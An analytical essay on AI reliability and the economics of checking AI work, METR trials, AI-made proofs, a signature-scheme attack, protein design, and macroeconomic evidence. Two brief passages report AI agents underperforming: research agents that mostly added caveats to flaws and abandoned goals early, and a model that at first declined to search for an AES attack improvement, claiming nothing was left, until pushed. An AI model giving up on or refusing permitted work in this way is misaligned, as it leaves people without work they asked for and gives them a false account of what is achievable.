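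The same arithmetic applies to time horizons. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, cites a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. If the model were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 93 minutes and 99% of the time on tasks of about 4 minutes.

This arithmetic is too pessimistic when an agent can notice and fix its mistakes. A programming agent, for example, runs its code, sees an error message and tries again.

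Agents don't always fix the problems they find. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes a test in which researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing. The papers' human authors reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both. The agents had used AI tools to review their own drafts and found many of the same problems as the human authors, but they mostly responded by adding caveats. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and spent less than half of their budget for model use.

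Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. Still, a human researcher who knew about a serious flaw and had time and money left would normally try to fix it.

Checking each step also doesn't help if the agent has misunderstood the request, because it can do every step correctly and still deliver the wrong thing. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi judges that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted.

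### When checking is worth the time

AI that often fails can still save time. Let H be the hours a person needs for a task, p the chance that the AI succeeds, and c the hours a person needs to check the result. If the person catches every failure and redoes the task from scratch, the average time spent is

c + (1 − p)H.

If an AI tries a task first, a person can check the result and do the whole task themselves if the AI failed. This saves time on average when the check takes less time than the AI's success rate multiplied by the time the person would need to do the task alone. For a four-hour task and a 46% success rate, the check must take under 1.84 hours. With a half-hour check, the person spends an average of 2.66 hours, a third less than doing the task alone, even though the AI fails more often than it succeeds.

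AI helps most where a computer can check the work. Checking then takes people almost no time, so a developer can have the AI make hundreds of attempts and keep one that works. AI can therefore be very useful for mathematical proofs at a success rate that would be far too low for legal advice. Other work is so hard to check that a person has to redo all of it, and AI can't save any time on that work until people stop checking it.

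Real checks also miss things. If a check catches a share d of the failures, and each missed failure later costs L hours, the average becomes

c + (1 − p)dH + (1 − p)(1 − d)L.

If the half-hour check in the example catches 90% of failures, AI saves time only when a missed failure wastes less than about 29 hours.

The cost of a missed failure also determines whether checking is worthwhile at all. For the same four-hour task and the same half-hour check, the break-even points are as follows:

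| AI success rate | Checking saves time if a missed failure costs more than |
|---|---|
| 46% | 5 hours |
| 90% | 10 hours |
| 99% | 60 hours |
| 99.9% | 560 hours |

If AI succeeds at a task 99% of the time, a company might reasonably stop checking an internal chart but keep checking code that could expose customer data. As AI improves, less of its work is worth checking, but the most dangerous work can remain worth checking for a long time.

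The model leaves out the time it takes to write instructions and the price of running the AI. It also assumes that a person working alone never makes a mistake, which biases the comparison against AI, and that a failed AI attempt is worthless, though a person can often repair it. If each repair took one hour in the four-hour example, the average time with a perfect half-hour check would fall from 2.66 hours to 1.04.

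### OpenAI's record with its own agents

The 46% in the example is OpenAI's estimate of its agents' success rate in October 2026 on two-to-four-hour research tasks, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

The October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents had done on the shorter ones, so the length of task that agents could complete 23% of the time at least doubled in seven months. If every step carried the same independent risk of failure, doubling the number of steps would square the success rate, reducing it from 46% to 21%, but OpenAI found that it fell only to 35%. The agents may have repaired many of their mistakes, or the longer tasks may have been easier than their length suggests.

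Success varied a lot with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures for particular tasks with the broader categories in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
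| Writing code for inference systems | 25% |

Under the cost model, using AI for a four-hour task saves time if checking its work takes less than 3.2 hours at the highest of these success rates, or less than one hour at the lowest.

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Researchers may have learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, which would overstate the improvement, or they may have become confident enough to hand over harder ones, which would understate it.

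OpenAI's way of judging success may make the agents look better than they are. In its first report on the subject, in September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably need the most oversight. People had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report. TechRadar adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct.

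Nobody could check all of this work closely. Infobae reports that the average researcher now runs the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day. A researcher who spent all eight hours of a workday checking would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work.

The researchers still value the agents highly. Infobae describes an internal poll in which 27 of 28 preferred OpenAI's latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence, but the cost model shows that these preferences could be reasonable even when agents fail more than half the time.

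People also still provide much of the direction. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they identified in GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of the researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At Google DeepMind, people steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes.

### Trials with experienced developers

A success rate can't show whether AI saves time, because it leaves out the time people spend writing instructions, waiting and making corrections. METR ran trials that include this time. Experienced programmers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR chose at random whether they could use AI for each one. With the tools of February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

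METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) published these results alongside the original one:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
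| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero effect. But the trial probably missed the work that AI speeds up most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

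Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change its result. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. If AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, the total saving is 22%. If the developer leaves those two out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5%.

METR thinks its estimates of the speed-up are probably lower bounds and calls them very weak evidence of its size. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models cause "material acceleration". METR's interviews with developers make this likely, but the trial results alone don't establish it, and an earlier METR study found that developers' estimates can be unreliable.

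Agents have also made it harder to define how long a task takes. If an agent works for three hours while the developer does something else, and the developer then spends 20 minutes on corrections, the task could be counted as taking three hours and 20 minutes or only the 20 minutes. METR is considering other designs, including short, better-paid trials and trials in which each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. The second design would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but the most enthusiastic AI users would be even less likely to sign up. The agents of late 2026 are also much more capable than the tools in either trial, so these results don't show how much time developers save now.

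### Do time horizons overstate real work?

Forecasters often use METR's time horizons to estimate when AI will be able to work without supervision. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks used to measure them are too artificial for this. A computer scores every answer, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the model's environment barely changes while it works.

METR acknowledged these differences in its original paper and rated its tasks for messiness. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that all but the shortest tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Witkin stresses that no model in the original results succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. That figure is out of date because it comes from models of early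 2025 and before, but even the messier half was fairly tidy compared with ordinary work.

Witkin also questions the human completion times that METR used to set the length of each task. METR recruited participants mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and had only about three successful attempts per task. Hourly pay gave participants a reason to work slowly, which could have made tasks look longer than they were. But METR also paid bonuses for finishing quickly, so the bias may be small. Separately, about a third of the task groups Witkin could check had public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

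ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human completion times as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting the failed human attempts that METR had ignored made the horizons 28% to 47% longer, so ignoring them had understated what AI can do. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may also have used stronger people for the harder tasks, which could bias the results, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

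The result supports METR's main defence, that the trend matters more than the exact horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* argued that even if its measurements were off by a factor of 10, the trend would lead within a decade to agents that could do many software tasks that take people days or weeks. A tenfold error equals about 3.3 doublings, or roughly two years at one doubling every seven months.

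This defence works only if AI improves about as fast at real work as it does at METR's tasks. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that it doesn't. Naam estimates from companies' internal data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths, or horizons, that Naam extrapolated from the models' capability scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

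Some of this gap comes from comparing the hours of people with different expertise. METR bases its task lengths on the time generally skilled programmers take, and Naam accepts that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's researchers are experts in their own work, so an hour of their time may correspond to several hours on METR's scale. But even a tenfold correction would leave a three- to fourfold gap.

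The choice of an 80% success rate also matters. OpenAI's agents succeed at 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. If their risk of failure were the same in every minute, they would succeed at 80% of tasks that take about 50 minutes, but they reach that rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes. They fail at short tasks more often than their results on long ones suggest, probably because some kinds of work don't suit them, regardless of length. A manager therefore can't use task length alone to decide what to check.

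Agents can become capable of completing much longer tasks some of the time without becoming much more reliable on short ones. This may explain why Naam sees slow progress while OpenAI's figures for longer tasks show rapid progress. Naam's criticism is therefore stronger as a warning about unsupervised work than as evidence that AI is improving slowly.

METR has since added tasks that depend more on judgement, in a November update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline above its bar for evaluation design, whereas models were clearly below it a year earlier. Models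 are getting better at this kind of work too, though METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Many other benchmarks can't measure high reliability. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular programming test, were broken. With that many faulty tasks, the test can't reliably distinguish a system that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 99% of the time, a difference that may determine whether anyone needs to check the work.

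### Loosening oversight in stages

An organisation can gather better evidence by checking everything at first and relaxing the checks as a system builds a record. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that a pilot began on 5 October in which Nolla Health's AI system can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, a narrower decision because the patient already has one.

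The table's last column shows what we could conclude with 95% confidence if doctors had found no errors by the end of each stage.

| Patients | What the doctor does | Error rate if the record is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Below 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards | Below 0.6% |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

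These limits and the 300 million miles for driverless cars come from the same rule. After *n* cases without an error, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*.

A perfect record over 100 patients doesn't rule out an error rate of 3%, which would mean 300 wrong prescriptions for every 10,000 patients. Such a record therefore justifies reviewing decisions afterwards only if a doctor can usually correct a mistake before it does much harm. That is plausible for a cream that irritates the skin, but the same record would be a poor reason to give AI this freedom with a drug that can cause lasting damage after one wrong dose.

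Moving to weekly samples requires more confidence that the error rate will stay low, because a sample can be slow to reveal a change. If a doctor checked 20 patients a week and the error rate rose to 1%, it would take about 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error.

The figures also hold only if doctors catch every mistake. If they caught only half, finding no mistakes in 100 patients would rule out only error rates above about 6%. A doctor who has just approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row may stop reading carefully. The state could test for this by adding deliberately wrong prescriptions for imaginary patients and counting how many the doctor rejects. It could also ask other doctors to treat the same cases without seeing the AI's choice. The AI may deserve more freedom if it makes fewer mistakes than doctors do.

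A good record applies only to the system and the patients that produced it. If Nolla replaced the underlying model or added stronger drugs, the first 500 cases would become much weaker evidence, and doctors should go back to closer checks for a while.

A pilot of this size cannot rule out rare but serious harm. Showing that fewer than one patient in 10,000 has a dangerous reaction would take about 30,000 patients without a single case. That is a good reason to start with acne creams, which are less likely to cause serious harm.

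## Evidence of transformation in science and the economy

AI has changed mathematics more than any other field. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, whereas a doctor has to read an AI system's prescription to judge whether it is safe. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in the titles and abstracts of papers. In the six months to December 2026, AI systems and people working with them resolved 32 of the top 100, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025.

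### Proofs in mathematics and complexity theory

The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about where the zeta function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with an internal version of Claude and released the proof on 20 November 2026.

By his own account, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge played an important part at the start. He saw that two quite different ideas worked together in a simplified setting and found the matching setting for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, less than six weeks. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), some of Claude's steps used mathematics Alpöge had not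 mastered.

The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which software can check each logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked it in a day. They used a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, confirmed with two separate tools that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement, and ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages.

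Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. There are fast methods for calculating the determinant of a large table, but the conjecture says there are none for the permanent, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size *n*.

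Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's proof establishes a lower bound of about e^(c(ln n)^(4/3)) operations, or n^(c(ln n)^(1/3)), where c is a constant. The exponent in the second form grows very slowly with *n* but eventually exceeds any fixed power. The best known method needs around 2ⁿ operations, which is far above the lower bound. People contributed little to the discovery, since Anthropic's paper names an internal Claude model as its author, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

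On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications. Researchers lowered the exponent to 2.81 in 1969 and to about 2.371 by 2024, and many expected it to reach 2 eventually (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). In October, OpenAI published a method that reaches 2.25, and several mathematicians soon proved the same result in other ways. The November proof rules out a lower exponent. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected such a limit to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

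This result won't make practical computing faster, because it describes how the work grows as the tables become ever larger. Most of the other results won't either. These results have changed what mathematicians know and how they work, but national accounts don't include theorems because nobody buys or sells them.

James Maynard, a winner of the Fields Medal, said that no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that mathematics is about asking why, and that this proof doesn't explain why. Explaining the proofs may take people years. Another result from the same week was a faster way of finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. Its three human authors wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that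 they had verified and simplified them.

Solving a problem seems to take little compute. For nine problems with usable data, Binder estimates an average of 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which costs about $110 and is enough for roughly 7,000 long answers from the imaginary model with 100 billion parameters. Translating a solution into Lean cost more, about $940 on average. The Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, cost far more, an estimated $2.7 million.

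These figures are very uncertain, and they cover only successful solutions. If AI had failed at 99 similar problems for each one it solved, each solution would have cost closer to $11,000. The figures also leave out the compute that developers used to train the models. Still, they suggest that if a model can do this work, there are enough chips for it to do a great deal of it.

### An attack on a signature scheme

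HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that would withstand quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in its mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The one researcher who supervised it had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management.

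Recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK now takes 2³⁸ operations instead of the expected 2⁶⁴, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break, and the attack harmed no one because nobody had deployed HAWK. But HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, which removes much of the reason for choosing it.

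Mythos also made an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. It at first declined to look for an improvement, responding that there was nothing left to find, until a researcher told it to try harder. The improved attack is still useless in practice. According to Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the two results differ greatly in quality.

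The two attacks also had to be checked differently. Anthropic could run the HAWK attack to see whether it recovered a key. The AES attack is too slow to run, so people had to follow the argument. Mythos found it in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was right.

### Protein design

Proteins are a harder test, because nobody can confirm by calculation alone that a new one works. OpenAI asked GPT-6.2 to design small proteins that would attach to five targets involved in cancer and other diseases. Its research partner Onava made 322 candidates and tested them in a laboratory, where 35 (10.9%) attached to their target, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026).

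Results varied widely by target, with one accounting for 18 of the 35 successes and another for only one. At the average success rate of 10.9%, a laboratory would have to test about 26 candidates to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that attaches, and many more for the hardest target.

GPT-6.2 did only part of the design. It wrote code that generated the shapes, a specialised biology model then proposed the sequences of chemical building blocks, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make. According to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, OpenAI's head of life sciences research, Joy Jiao, said that key stages still need specialised systems. OpenAI also acknowledges that an earlier study of one such system, RFdiffusion, reported higher success rates, though the two studies filtered their candidates differently.

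GPT-6.2 has not yet let biologists do something that was impossible before, and a protein that attaches to its target must still pass years of trials in people before it can become a medicine. The result matters because OpenAI built GPT-6.2 for general use, and it came close to tools that biologists had built specifically for protein design. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* points out that researchers can move it to a different design task by changing the written instructions, whereas a specialised model may need new software or more training.

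### What these fields have in common

In each of these cases, someone could tell a good answer from a bad one with reasonable effort and expense. Lean can check a proof, a test key can check an attack, and a laboratory assay can check a protein. Failures also do little harm. A wrong proof hurts nobody, and when 287 of the proteins didn't attach, only the work of making them was lost. AI can therefore be valuable in such fields even with a low success rate.

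Easy checking helps developers as well as users, because training models to reason requires rewarding correct answers. We would therefore expect AI to improve fastest in the same fields where its mistakes matter least, and this is roughly what has happened.

People disagree about whether the ability extends further. Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including the work of making better AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls that possible, but also raises the possibility of AI that solves the hardest problems in mathematics and struggles to plan a wedding. Much of the work in the economy is more like planning a wedding. For example, a manager may not learn for years whether a new strategy was good, and can't try it a thousand times.

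### Growth, and where it comes from

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). That is fast for a rich country, but growth can come from building AI as well as from using it. Axios attributes the latest upward revision of the growth estimate to consumer spending and to business investment driven by the AI build-out.

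Building a data centre adds to GDP during construction, even if nobody ever uses it, but spending on data centres adds to GDP growth only while that spending is rising. If a country raises it from 2% to 3% of GDP in a year, growth that year is about one percentage point higher, but the boost disappears if spending then stays at 3%. A slowdown in spending on compute would therefore reduce growth well before anyone knew what the finished data centres were worth.

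The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in software and information-processing equipment accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only about 4% of GDP. This figure overstates AI's contribution because the category includes ordinary computers and software, and the US imports much of the equipment. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so a $10 billion purchase of servers adds only $2 billion if $8 billion of it goes to foreign factories. Official statistics have no separate line for AI, and nobody can give its exact contribution for 2026.

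Productivity is a better measure of whether AI makes work more efficient. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year before. This growth is close to the average since the Second World War and at the low end of the range for the past two years. AI may have offset a slowdown, but the figure shows no acceleration.

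Workers' share of income has changed more. Pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 may be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Replacing workers with AI would lower this share, but so would high profits at companies that sell chips and computing, and the share has drifted down since about 2000, long before language models. If AI were replacing labour on a large scale, output per hour should also be rising unusually fast.

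### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known argument for small effects comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect within ten years by the average saving on those tasks:

- AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these. That gives 4.6% of all tasks.
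- Early trials suggested that AI saved 27% of labour costs. Labour was about 53.5% of the cost of the tasks, so the total cost fell by about 14.4%.

Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives about 0.66%, which is how much Acemoglu expected AI to raise productivity over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. He lowered the figure to about 0.53% because the tasks AI takes on later will be harder.

The inputs now look dated. The savings came from trials of early chatbots, and the 23% came from research on the cost of computer vision. AI has become far cheaper since then, so more uses should be worth paying for.

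Simple multiplication underestimates the gain in output from large savings, because companies can use the resources they save elsewhere. If total costs fall by a fraction *x*, the same resources produce 1/(1 − *x*) times as much.

| Share of tasks | Cost saving on them | Productivity gain over ten years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 14.4% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 3% | 0.3% |
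| 20% | 50% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 2.9% |
| 100% | 53.5% | 115% | 8% |

A gain of 1.1% a year would raise US growth by about half, which would be a success on the scale of earlier general-purpose technologies. The last row assumes that AI does all human work at no cost. Even then, growth falls well short of 30% a year, because buildings, machines and materials still cost money. Acemoglu's method can't produce explosive growth with any realistic inputs, since it leaves out the feedback loops that the argument for explosive growth depends on. It is therefore a good way to estimate AI's effect if AI remains a useful tool, but it can't show that AI will remain just a useful tool.

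Later estimates are mostly higher. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) applied the same method to other published inputs and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, with a range of 0.07 to 1.24. The Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) projected a total gain of 1.5% by 2035. Anthropic estimated from 100,000 conversations with Claude that the models of late 2025 could add 1.8 percentage points a year if everyone adopted them within a decade. It later cut this to between 1.0 and 1.2 to account for tasks Claude fails at.

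### Jobs and wages

The clearest evidence of job losses concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed jobs after late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same jobs did not fall. The decline among young workers was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. Pay changed much less than employment.

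The comparison controls for anything that affected a whole company, such as falling sales, but it can't rule out causes that hit junior programmers in particular. For example, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and rising interest rates then made them cut back.

Other studies find little effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had saved users about 3% of their time, but two years after the launch of ChatGPT they had not measurably changed earnings or hours. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the US was changing only slightly faster than it had when earlier technologies such as the internet arrived.

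These findings can all be true. Suppose young people in the most exposed jobs make up 2% of the workforce. If 13% of their jobs disappeared, total employment would fall by only 0.26%. That is too small to stand out in national figures, even though a new graduate in computer science would feel the effect strongly. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, found a similar pattern in *Labor market impacts of AI*. Unemployment had not risen systematically among exposed workers, but young people seemed to be finding jobs in exposed occupations less often. The result for young people was only just statistically significant.

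All of this evidence predates the agents of late 2026. The Danish data also come from a country with strong job protection, and from a period when most people used AI to draft text. The studies are good evidence that chatbots did not cause mass unemployment in their first few years, but much weaker evidence about the effects of systems that can finish a day's work.

### Why a delay fits both views

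In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson gave a reason why productivity figures may lag. A new technology brings gains only after companies have retrained people and redesigned their work, as factory owners had to do with electric motors. Statisticians count the hours spent on these changes but leave out most of what they produce, so measured productivity dips before it rises.

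Suppose a company's 100 employees produce $10 million a year. It moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI, and output falls to $9 million. Measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten employees are creating something of value. When they finish, they return to ordinary work, and the 100 employees produce $12 million a year. Measured productivity then rises by 33%, although the true improvement is 20%.

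Someone who expects AI to spread like electricity would predict a long early period with little gain, and so would someone who expects a transformation once companies have reorganised. The start of the curve looks the same whether the eventual gain is 20% or twentyfold, or the redesign turns out to be a waste of money.

However, the J-curve can explain only a limited shortfall in measured productivity, because unmeasured investment hides only about as much output as companies divert to it. If they moved 2% of all working time to reorganisation, measured productivity would fall once by about 2%. That could easily hide the modest gains in most of the estimates, but not an economy already growing by 30% a year. The current figures are therefore compatible with a future transformation, but not with one that is already well under way across the whole economy.

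### Use and dependence

AI has spread unusually quickly. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, compared with 100 million for ChatGPT in 2023. PPC Land reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before. OpenAI's weekly count and Google's monthly count aren't directly comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month usually counts only as a monthly user. Many people also use both companies' products.

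The number of AI users does not show how much they depend on it, because a person who asks for a recipe counts the same as a company that could not deliver its product without AI. Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring dependence in *Firm Data on AI*, which surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their companies used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. More than 80% of companies reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is far more than Acemoglu estimated but still far too little to be transformative.

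One test of dependence on AI is what would happen if it stopped working for a week. Most chatbot users would be inconvenienced and go back to search engines and colleagues. Software companies would probably slow down a great deal, since AI now writes much of their code. Complexity theorists already take AI assistance for granted. Aaronson mentions a new result about quantum computing that would have ranked among the best of 2025, and says that by November 2026 its author's use of AI surprised no one.
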